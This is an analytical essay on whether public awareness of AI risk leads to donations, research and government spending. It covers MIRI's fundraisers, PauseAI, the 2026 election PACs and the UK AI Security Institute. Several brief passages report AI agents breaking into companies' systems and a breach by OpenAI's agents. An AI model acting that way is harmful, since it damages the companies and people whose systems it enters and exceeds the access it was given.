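Almost everyone knows that a nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people, yet independent groups working to prevent one have depended on very few donors. The MacArthur Foundation, which had funded work on international security since 1984, estimated that it provided about 45% of these groups' philanthropic funding. In early 2021 it announced that it was leaving the field. It set aside $30 million for final grants, made the last of them in 2022, and planned to finish by the end of 2023.

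The foundation still thought the danger was serious, but it explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within the time it had allowed. People seem to have had much the same doubt when they told Rethink Priorities that nuclear weapons were important but were less keen to donate.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while the MacArthur Foundation was winding down its nuclear programme, and nuclear threats returned to the news. The foundation did not reverse its decision, though its evaluators later wrote that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Toma (2022), writing four months into the war, expected the field to be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, even allowing for new funders such as Longview, which also funds AI safety. That is less than 1% of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. One rich person could have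 covered the gap, or 100,000 worried people giving $50 a year each.

The nuclear comparison suggests that people can know about a danger for generations without many of them paying to reduce it, and that a large donor may leave if it sees no progress. AI safety is at least as vulnerable to losing a large donor, since Coefficient's share of its funding is larger than MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding was. But AI safety groups can do technical research that companies might use, while charities can do little about government-owned nuclear weapons except study policy and try to influence it. Some founders of AI companies also became billionaires young while worrying about what AI might do, and the nuclear weapons industry produced no similar group.

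### What was left of the Ice Bucket Challenge

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves pouring iced water over their heads and challenged friends to do the same or give money to fight ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. The ALS Association, an American charity, received $115 million at its national office, compared with an average income of $20.2 million over the previous four years. The campaign raised more than $220 million worldwide, according to The Forward's *Ice Bucket Challenge Hasn't Beaten ALS Yet*.

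When the charities repeated the Ice Bucket Challenge the following August, the ALS Association raised $500,000, less than 1% of what it had raised the first time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a Second Go-Around, Response to 'Ice-Bucket Challenge' Is Muted* (2015) also reports on a smaller research group, the ALS Therapy Development Institute. It gained 60,000 first-time donors and $4 million in 2014, but a year later its returning donors numbered in the hundreds. If that means fewer than a thousand, over 98% of the new donors did not give again in the second campaign.

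Some of the gain lasted. The ALS Association's income averaged $28.4 million a year in the four years after the challenge, about 40% more than before. This probably overstates how many new donors it kept, because a charity with tens of millions of dollars in reserve also earns money from investments. Even with investment income included, the extra came to about $33 million over the four years, well under a third of what the challenge raised in 2014. The 2014 sum was also valuable in itself, since it equalled nearly six years of the old income. The ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019) credits it with a 187% rise in annual research funding and with helping to find five new genes connected to the disease.

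The failure of the second campaign counts against the claim that awareness brings funding. As the charities pointed out, more people knew what ALS was in August 2015 than in July 2014. If ignorance had held donations back, the second campaign should have done well. But the novelty had gone, and friends were no longer challenging each other by name in front of everyone they both knew. Most of the 2.5 million new donors had probably thought little about ALS before somebody challenged them. They gave about $46 each and learned about the disease along the way, so in this case giving spread awareness at least as much as awareness led to giving.

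An AI safety charity couldn't count on repeating even the first summer of the Ice Bucket Challenge. Donors can meet people with ALS, three of whom helped start the challenge, and nobody had to believe a disputed forecast to join in. Raising the same $115 million for AI safety would add about a fifth to what the field received in 2025, but probably for only one year.

### Would awareness make the next appeal work better?

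Supporters of outreach can accept nearly all of this and still expect outreach to increase donations. In 2010, anyone raising money for AI safety had to explain the danger before asking for help. Now the explanation is often unnecessary, and a donor is less likely to seem eccentric. On this view, awareness rarely produces a gift by itself but makes people more likely to give when asked, so an experiment that measures donations ten minutes after a video would miss most of the benefit.

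The best evidence that attention to a shared threat can help a charity's appeal comes from the pandemic. In *COVID-19 and Pro-Sociality*, researchers showed people in England an appeal for Save the Children and let them divide a bonus between themselves and the charity. Some saw an extra paragraph about how COVID-19 was harming children, with no mention of what the charity would do about it. The paragraph increased donations, and people also gave more when there was more news coverage of the pandemic in their area. But the appeal had two advantages that no AI safety charity has yet: COVID-19 was already killing people whom readers knew, and Save the Children was a household name with an obvious use for the money.

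The evidence is less direct on whether embarrassment keeps people from giving. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) describes a "climate of silence", in which people underestimate how many others are concerned and so say little themselves. *New study* (Law and Syropoulos, 2026) similarly reports that most Americans in both parties say they care about people who will live centuries from now but rarely mention it. Others may therefore assume that they don't care. If people make the same mistake about AI, publicity could correct it and make giving less embarrassing.

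Learning that the neighbours worry about AI might help, because it shows a person that worrying is normal, but it doesn't show that anyone donates. The radio station's callers in Shang and Croson's study already knew that other people liked the station, and they gave more after hearing about another member's gift. A charity hoping for the same effect would have to publicise its donors as well as the danger of AI.

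## Did donations rise when AI risk became famous?

Public awareness of AI risk has surged four times since 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warnings from well-known scientists brought it to wide attention in 2014 and 2015. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and two open letters about the dangers of AI followed the next spring. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in the autumn of 2025. In 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and AI became an issue in the American midterm elections. If awareness brings funding, charities that rely on donations should have received more after each surge than before it.

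Comparing donations before and after AI risk became famous is a weaker test than an experiment, because other things that affect giving changed at the same time. But donors were giving their own money, while participants in the experiments were mostly giving away small bonuses. MIRI has the most useful record because it has been asking for donations since 2000, with some long gaps.

### The summer of 2015

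Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, opened its summer 2015 fundraiser by listing the publicity AI risk had received that year: the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, the first AI safety workshops at the main machine learning conferences, and public warnings from Bill Gates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Sam Altman. Soares (2015) wrote that the issue had been "nearly invisible" in most conversations about AI a year or two earlier.

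MIRI's 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any of its earlier fundraisers. The Tallinn–Evans challenge of 2010–11 raised $250,000 if it met its goal, half of it from the backers. MIRI offered no match in 2015, and the large donors who would normally have funded one gave directly to the fundraiser. The totals are comparable because both include large donors' money, and the 2015 total is about two and a half times the earlier one.

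MIRI's donations were already growing by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. If fundraisers had kept growing at that rate, the one in summer 2015 would have raised about $580,000, only $50,000 less than it did. Three years are too few to establish a reliable trend, and a couple of generous donors could account for the difference either way. Still, the first big surge of publicity had no obvious effect on donations to MIRI.

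The average gift was about $2,400, which suggests most of the money came from well-paid and committed people. Soares had published five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, with a plan for each. MIRI passed the second target, $500,000, and got less than halfway to the third.

Two large donors gave much more. Musk gave $10 million for research grants, sixteen times what all 263 of MIRI's donors gave, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to the same programme. MIRI's researchers shared in four of the grants. The publicity of 2014 and 2015 may therefore have helped MIRI more through Musk than through people who read about his warnings in the news.

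### ChatGPT arrived as FTX collapsed

ChatGPT made AI widely known, but the surge in public attention in 2023 is the hardest one to study. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been financing a charitable fund that had quickly become an important source of money for AI safety, and the fund could no longer pay all the grants it had promised. A comparison of the field's income in 2022 and 2023 would therefore mix the effects of the fraud at FTX with those of ChatGPT.

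The best-known organisations also had little need of small donors in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had received about $665 million from Buterin two years earlier. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement in May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, relied mainly on large grants. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Most donations follow a request, so these groups probably missed some that newly worried people would have made.

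In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought that the AI safety community had grown rapidly in the years after ChatGPT but that funding had not kept pace. This was an impression, but he had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he had seen who was applying. Publicity attracts people who want to work on a problem as well as people who want to fund it, and the workers may arrive sooner, since a student who becomes worried can apply for a grant within months. A field's funding can therefore rise after a surge of publicity and still be scarcer relative to the number of people seeking it.

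Todd also said that Good Ventures, the largest funder, had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. That decision affected the think tanks that lost grants far more than any open letter did.

One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported selling $200,000 more OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, to have money to donate quickly. This is unusually direct evidence that an article can bring in money, because the donor described what they would have done without it, though they might have given the money later anyway. The article was also written for people who already cared about AI safety, and this donor owned shares in an AI company.

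### After the bestseller

MIRI had pivoted from technical research to warning about superintelligent AI, and in 2025 it put most of its effort into outreach, centred on the book. Three months after the book was published, MIRI launched a fundraiser with a $6 million target (MIRI, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million.

Individual donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the whole match but well short of MIRI's target. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026. The table's figures come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and the sums for new and returning donors are calculated from their percentages.

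| Source | Donors | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New individual donors | 195 | $0.68M | 4% |
| Returning individual donors | 155 | $1.12M | 7% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | 1 | $1.6M | 10% |
| Anonymous donor, January 2026 | 1 | $2.9M | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 1 | $10M | 61% |

The 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each on average, far more than most people give to a charity they have just discovered. The book did not necessarily bring them in. MIRI hadn't run a fundraiser for six years, and in that time the donors could have learned about AI risk from ChatGPT, the open letters, a podcast or a friend. Some may have switched from another AI safety group.

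Even so, the new donors could be a reasonable return on a book. If it had 100,000 readers by December, including all 195 new donors, about one reader in 500 would have donated. That is better than Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 of one helpful supporter per thousand readers. The gifts would come to almost $7 per reader. The true figure is probably lower, since some of these donors would have given without the book, but even a fairly low figure could justify writing one.

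Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave $12.9 million, about nineteen times what the new donors gave. The immediate reason for the anonymous gift was that MIRI had fallen short of its goal, and the donor offered in January to make up the difference. Moskovitz already knew about AI risk, because his foundation had been funding work on it for a decade. The book might still have influenced him by showing that MIRI could do something well. Karnofsky had once declined to recommend the Singularity Institute partly because he wanted to see an impressive achievement first, and outsiders can recognise a bestseller as an achievement more easily than a theorem about self-improving machines. This influence is a guess, because Moskovitz's reasons aren't public.

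### Other reasons why donations rise and fall

A matching offer and a deadline may explain much of what the individual donors gave. By 25 December, MIRI had received only $514,853. Supporters had begun to worry that it would lose much of the match, and one publicised the appeal on Twitter. MIRI received another $1,287,584 by the end of the year, including $582,427 on the last day. In the United States, 31 December is also the last day to make a gift that is tax-deductible for that year. If the book had been the main reason people gave, more would presumably have given in the first three weeks of December, when the book was newer.

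The match may have added little to AI safety funding overall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already spent most of its money on AI, so without the match, the $1.6 million might well have gone to another AI safety group. MIRI describes the December total as its largest fundraising result ever, but nearly half of it came from the match.

Falling cryptocurrency prices probably reduced donations to MIRI in 2025. Prices were down for much of the last quarter, and MIRI noted that donors with cryptocurrency had given generously in boom years. If prices hadn't fallen, the bestseller might have seemed to bring in considerably more money. During the boom at the end of 2017, Buterin alone gave about $764,000, which was more than all 195 new donors combined gave after the bestseller.

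When AI improves quickly, more people become frightened of it, and people who own part of an AI company become richer. Donations to AI safety can therefore rise along with public worry even if no donor pays attention to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. He asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and thought the chance might be higher.

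The collapse of FTX is a partial test, because it took away donors' wealth just before public interest in AI soared. Todd reports that funding in the following years was tight for the number of people seeking it. One case can't settle the matter, especially when so much else changed, but it suggests that donors' wealth can matter more than public attention.

### Grassroots groups without money

By the autumn of 2026, conditions seemed good for a charity that wanted to raise money from citizens worried about AI. Most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and millions had heard about the risk of extinction during the September panic. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

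Yet groups trying to turn this concern into a mass movement say they are short of money. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, started in 2023 and has run on less than $600,000 in total. It has built a presence in more than 15 countries, held a conference at the European Parliament and organised a 300-person protest in London, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far. In 2026 it warned that its money would last only until October. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own finances.

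PauseAI receives little money for the number of people who seem to agree with it. If the AP-NORC poll is right, about 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. If one in ten thousand of them gave $20 a year, that would be about $340,000, considerably more than PauseAI has spent in an average year across all funding sources and countries. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, with a $36 million grant, according to Stan. That grant is at least sixty times what PauseAI has received since it began.

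Vael Gates, who founded another of these groups, wrote in a late-November roundup, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), that grassroots organisations were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and needed money within weeks. Most of the groups wrote their own entries in the roundup, and nobody checked them independently. Organisations asking for money also have a reason to stress how little they have. But PauseAI's total is so small that its complaint is easy to believe.

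One explanation is that these groups have been asking the wrong people. PauseAI made its detailed appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Gates posted the roundup on LessWrong. Gates's own group, Humans in Control, also advertised there for donors and volunteers, though it said its work was aimed at the broader public. Readers of these sites already know about AI risk, and many already give to other charities that work on it. They tend to compare charities closely, and several readers of PauseAI's appeal wanted to know more about its relationship with PauseAI US before they would judge it. The wider public might give more readily, but a group with $200,000 a year can't afford much advertising to test this.

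Another explanation is that people worry about AI, but not about what these groups most want to prevent. Humans in Control says one reason it might fail is that people who care about jobs and child safety may not want to organise around a loss of control over AI. The group tries to connect those concerns to loss of control in its presentations, but a parent who fears that a chatbot will harm her daughter may still prefer to give to a children's charity.

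Concerned people may also contribute time instead of money. Humans in Control, which began in January 2026, is mainly looking for volunteers who will recruit and lead their own teams. If 1,000 people each gave such a group two hours a week of work it would otherwise have paid for at $20 an hour, their work would be worth about $2 million a year. That is ten times PauseAI's average annual spending, and none of it would appear as a donation. Volunteers still need coordinators, however, who usually need a salary.

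Some of the shortage is also voluntary. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. A group that wants to hold those companies to account has good reason for this rule, but it excludes gifts from Anthropic's founders. Such a group depends more than others on ordinary donors and on the few large funders without ties to the AI companies, many of whom prefer to fund research.

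### Who paid for the election campaigns?

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on 14 October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on political races in the 2026 election cycle. That is eighty times the funding PauseAI has had in three years.

Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Some of the super PACs received money from nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The known donors were mostly people and institutions close to the AI industry:

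- Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own network of super PACs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the super PACs.
- Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, raised $11.7 million. According to Gage, its backers include employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.
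- Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed a group called You Can Push Back.
- Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street paid for another group, Dream NYC.
- Curi also names individual researchers, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research.

The teachers' union is the closest thing on this list to the general public, but its leaders decide how to spend members' dues, so the members didn't each choose to fund AI safety. Public concern about AI may have influenced the leaders, so awareness could bring in money this way even if very few individuals donate.

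It is unclear who supplied some of the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. This money can't have come from Anthropic's first $20 million, which was legally restricted to education and public awareness, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. Small donors could have supplied part of it, but anonymity is more useful to large donors.

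The opposition seems to have prompted many of these donors to give. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw the super PAC's early fundraising and campaigning. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency companies' money had an outsized influence on candidates. Other donors gave similar reasons. Eliosoff was already active in New York's effective altruism community, so he probably knew about AI risk well before 2026, but he started giving when there was a rich opponent and an election to win.

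Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, give more weight to the year's incidents and the backlash that followed. The timing only partly supports this explanation. At the end of March, one of the main safety PACs had about $1 million and another had just under $500,000, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By late April, pro-safety groups had spent $3.34 million, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). An unofficial tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put their spending at $18.9 million by 22 June, before the public had heard of that summer's incidents. Gage reports that it had reached $44.4 million by 6 November, slightly less than Curi's earlier figure because Gage's total leaves out individuals' gifts to candidates.

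If the trackers are comparable, the groups spent about $2 million a week between late April and late June, and $1.3 million a week from then until just after the election. Some of the early spending was for primaries, so the drop doesn't show that donors lost interest when the incidents came to light. Some of the later money may well have been a reaction to the incidents. But the groups spent nearly $19 million too early for the incidents to explain it, and Anthropic's support and the fight with Leading the Future seem more likely causes.

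Public anger may have done more to reduce funding for the campaign against AI regulation. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin think reporting by their own publication, Transformer, contributed to the revolt, though they aren't neutral judges of that. If they are right, articles about a donor helped keep $25 million from the campaign. That amount is more than half of what the safety groups spent, but it would not appear in any AI safety group's accounts.

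Not everyone would count the $48 million as AI safety funding. Gage groups Guardrails Alliance with the "AI populists", who object mainly to who controls AI, rather than with groups that fear the technology itself. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the AI companies and executives who have given more than $180 million to gain political influence. On this view, Anthropic is paying to shape the rules it will have to follow. Its founders' worries about AI may be sincere, but corporate money of this kind is poor evidence that public fear of AI leads people to donate.

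### A third more donors in ten years

The number of people who gave to MIRI's fundraisers grew by only a third between 2015 and 2025, from 263 to about 350, even though AI risk went from a specialist worry to the subject of a bestseller. The 2025 count is a little too low because MIRI treated all anonymous donors as one person. The average gift more than doubled, from $2,400 to over $5,100, and the total from individuals almost tripled, or roughly doubled after inflation. MIRI therefore raised more mainly because donors gave more on average. Many people who worked in technology had become richer over the decade, and some supporters may have become more worried.

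By 2025, a newly worried person had many more groups to choose from, so some people who would once have given to MIRI surely gave to others. But if millions of people had been ready to donate, some of those other groups should have raised a lot of money from small gifts, and PauseAI, which was founded in the middle of the surge, did not.

The records suggest that publicity does lead ordinary people to donate, but hundreds of them rather than hundreds of thousands. It also seems to work best on people who are already close to the subject and earn well. Rich donors appear to rely less on publicity to learn about the danger, since most of those who gave in 2025 and 2026 had known about it for years. They needed an occasion to give, such as a fundraiser that had fallen short or an opponent with $100 million.

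The value of MIRI's 195 new donors will depend on how many keep giving. If half of them gave the same amount again each year for five years, they would add $1.7 million, more than all of MIRI's individual donors gave in 2013. The Ice Bucket Challenge is a reason to expect that fewer than half will, although someone who gives $3,500 to prevent human extinction has probably thought about it longer than someone who gave $46 because a friend dared them. A few of MIRI's supporters have stayed for decades. Edwin Evans, who gave three quarters of the Singularity Institute's donations in the spring of 2004, was still among the larger donors to the December 2025 fundraiser.

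## Does public attention change research priorities and public spending?

People who worry about AI but never donate may still pay for safety work through their taxes. Researchers can also move into the field without any donation to it, keeping their existing salaries and students but working on a different problem. These routes can involve far more money than individual gifts. In October 2026 the British government promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million (about $161 million), roughly ninety times what individual donors gave MIRI in the fundraiser after the bestseller.

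The effect of public attention on research priorities and public spending is harder to trace than its effect on donations, because a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, may prompt both publicity and policy.

### A conference without reporters

In January 2015 about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for four days of talks on the future of AI. The organising committee included Stuart Russell, research leaders from Google and Microsoft, and the three founders of DeepMind (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organisers kept the media out and told participants not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. The conference was targeted outreach to scientists, not a public campaign.

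The programme also put superintelligence, its strangest topic, among more familiar ones. Participants heard about AI's effects on jobs and the law, and discussed superintelligence on the second afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

The institute published its open letter soon afterwards. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, the first drafts came from Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher, and more than 5,000 people eventually signed. Conn (2015) wrote in a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. Signing took almost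 no effort, so this is only weak evidence that they meant to change their work. The letter came with a list of research priorities, which Soares said drew heavily on MIRI's work. Thousands of scientists were therefore endorsing some of a small charity's ideas, presented under better-known names.

Musk's $10 million gift followed, and he gave the scientists' support as a reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which appeared in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The press coverage that Conn lists, from the BBC to the Financial Times, was about the letter and the gift, so it can't have caused either. The publicity around *Superintelligence* came earlier and may have helped persuade busy professors to attend. The scientists' attention helped bring about the grants, and most of the public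 attention came later.

### What the 37 grants paid for

Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied for the money. The Future of Life Institute had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute chose 37 projects. Conn puts the total at $7 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

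Three of the projects were about how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University worked on systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations. Another team planned toy models of a machine with no incentive to resist its programmers' corrections. Others studied autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI. Many of the grants were small, averaging around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student.

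After a year and a half, the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, by the institute's own count. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) also assesses which projects would have happened anyway. Its staff picked out four that seemed especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others that looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would quite likely have done similar work regardless, and some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead. The staff hadn't studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. If they were right about the nine, the clearest cases of new and useful research made up about a quarter of the projects.

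They had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Any attempt to use money or publicity to change what scientists study faces this problem, because rewriting a proposal is much easier than changing a research programme. Soares had a related fear in 2015, that the new interest might go entirely to short-term problems such as making drones and driverless cars safer.

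The small grants may have put off some of the people the field most needed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy's staff they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the likely award was modest. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions did withdraw between rounds. The staff thought this might partly explain why few of the funded projects were about deep learning, the technique later used to build ChatGPT.

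The best evidence that the letter influenced public money concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including language like the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. Outreach to scientists therefore helped change what a government agency invited people to study, though how much money followed is unclear. Open Philanthropy's staff also suspected, without specific evidence, that interest in the grants contributed to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency.

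### How a British fund for AI growth became a safety institute

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, justified the funding mainly by economic growth and Britain's need for its own capabilities. The announcement presented safety largely as a way to make businesses and the public confident enough to use the technology, so it gives little reason to think that fear of AI produced the funding.

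The government promised light-touch regulation in March, but the New Statesman reported in June that officials had begun briefing journalists about a harder line, as scientists issued apocalyptic warnings and people panicked about ChatGPT.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks of AI. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. He also got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

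However, TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, which would be before the statement came out on 30 May. Either Sunak had seen the statement in advance or the two people misremembered what he asked about. If he had seen it, a warning from experts influenced him before the public had read it.

In the June speech Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". That month the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce and its spending. In April he had published a widely read essay in the Financial Times warning that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. The government did not say that it chose him because of the essay, and he was already well known in British technology.

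In November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's job as testing new models for risks ranging from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely". Seven months earlier, the government had described the taskforce's work in terms of pilots in public services.

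Officials have explained the change in several ways:

- In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from Britain's science and technology department, the ministerial foreword calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".
- Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told members of Parliament that companies were about to spend 10 to 100 times as much on new models as on GPT-4, without knowing what those models would be able to do. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he treats the public's interest in AI as a result of all this investment.
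- Sunak, interviewed for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), recalled the three company heads telling him that AI was improving at a pace "surprising even to them".

None of the politicians credits pressure from voters. They might prefer not to admit that they reacted to a panic, but their account fits the order of events. Public attention didn't cause the £100 million in funding. Warnings from scientists and executives, some made in public and others in meetings at Downing Street, probably helped redirect it to AI safety. The wider public also became alarmed around the time of this change, and ChatGPT contributed to both the alarm and the change.

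### The British budget since then

The institute is now one of the largest government bodies of its kind, with about 100 employees. Its known funding looks like this:

| Decision | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100M | Initial funding for the taskforce |
| Budget for 2025/26 | £66M | One year |
| Plans published in October 2025 | £240M | Four years from 2026/27, at £60M a year |
| October 2026 | £120M extra | Not stated |

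DSIT (2025) planned a small cut to the institute's budget followed by four flat years, and described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. It published this plan in the autumn when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. Budgets take months to prepare, so the book could hardly have changed that one. But two and a half years of wide public interest since ChatGPT hadn't led to a plan for steady growth either.

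The extra £120 million came a year later. If the government spreads it over the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year instead of £60 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase with security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put pressure on governments to act. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government explained the increase by saying that Britain would only get the economic benefits of AI if it could withstand cyber, biological and other threats. The finance minister, John Healey, also said he shared working people's concerns, but the money he linked to their worries about jobs was a separate £10 million a year for studying AI's effects on work.

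Public attention accompanied this increase and may have helped cause it. The incidents alone might have been enough to prompt the increase, since the institute tests the same companies' models and its staff would have understood the danger without news coverage. Publicity could still have made it easier for Healey to find the money in a tight budget.

Some of the money reaches researchers outside the government through the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. In February 2026 the programme had more than £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund is about five times the value of the 2015 grants, but not all of it is public money, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

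A government that supports a research body also shapes its priorities. In February 2025 ministers renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, by then its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But as Fortune (2025) pointed out, Sunak had also asked it to look at social harms, and it had invited grant applications on them. The new focus suits people who fear catastrophe, but anyone whose worry about biased software helped build support for the institute in 2023 would have reason to feel let down.

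### The same publicity, much less money in America

The United States set up a similar institute at the same time as Britain, and now calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Britain's £60 million a year is about $80 million, and Britain has a fifth of the population, so the British government spends around forty times as much per person.

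People in Britain and the United States had used ChatGPT and seen the same open letters, but their governments treated AI safety differently, apparently because of who was in office and what they wanted. Sunak decided to make AI safety a British speciality, and the Labour government that replaced him kept the country's AI safety institute. In Washington, many Republicans were hostile to an agency that might slow down an important industry. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the US center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

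In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make the center permanent in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Public worry about AI was already high by then, so it could have played a part. But after three years of public attention, the center had won only a committee vote and a budget smaller than many private grants.

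### Where the new researchers came from

Many more people now work on AI safety. MIRI had a research team of three in the summer of 2015. Stephen McAleese made two rough counts of the whole field and estimated that it had about 400 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of around 40% a year. The number doing technical research doubled from 300 to 600, while the number doing policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. Some of the increase may come from the second count including organisations that the first missed.

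The timing of the growth is consistent with publicity being a cause, and publicity also helps to explain why policy work grew faster than technical research. Once politicians were asking about AI, organisations had a reason to hire people who could answer their questions. A policy analyst can also switch from another subject more quickly than someone can train as a machine learning researcher.

Grants explain this growth less well, since FTX collapsed just before it began and Todd's impression was that funding then lagged behind it. If grants had been driving the growth, the number of people seeking them should have fallen when funding fell. Grant funding still limits how many newcomers can stay, since few people can work unpaid for long.

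The effect of company hiring is harder to separate from that of publicity. ChatGPT made AI famous and also made AI companies rich enough to employ larger safety teams, so publicity and safety teams would both have grown after 2022 even if news coverage had led no students to choose the field. Government hiring probably explains only a small part of the increase. The British institute's 100 or so employees would account for a seventh of it if they had all been new to AI safety, but some had moved from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Publicity probably caused a good part of the growth in policy work, but for technical research it is safest to conclude only that the two grew at the same time.

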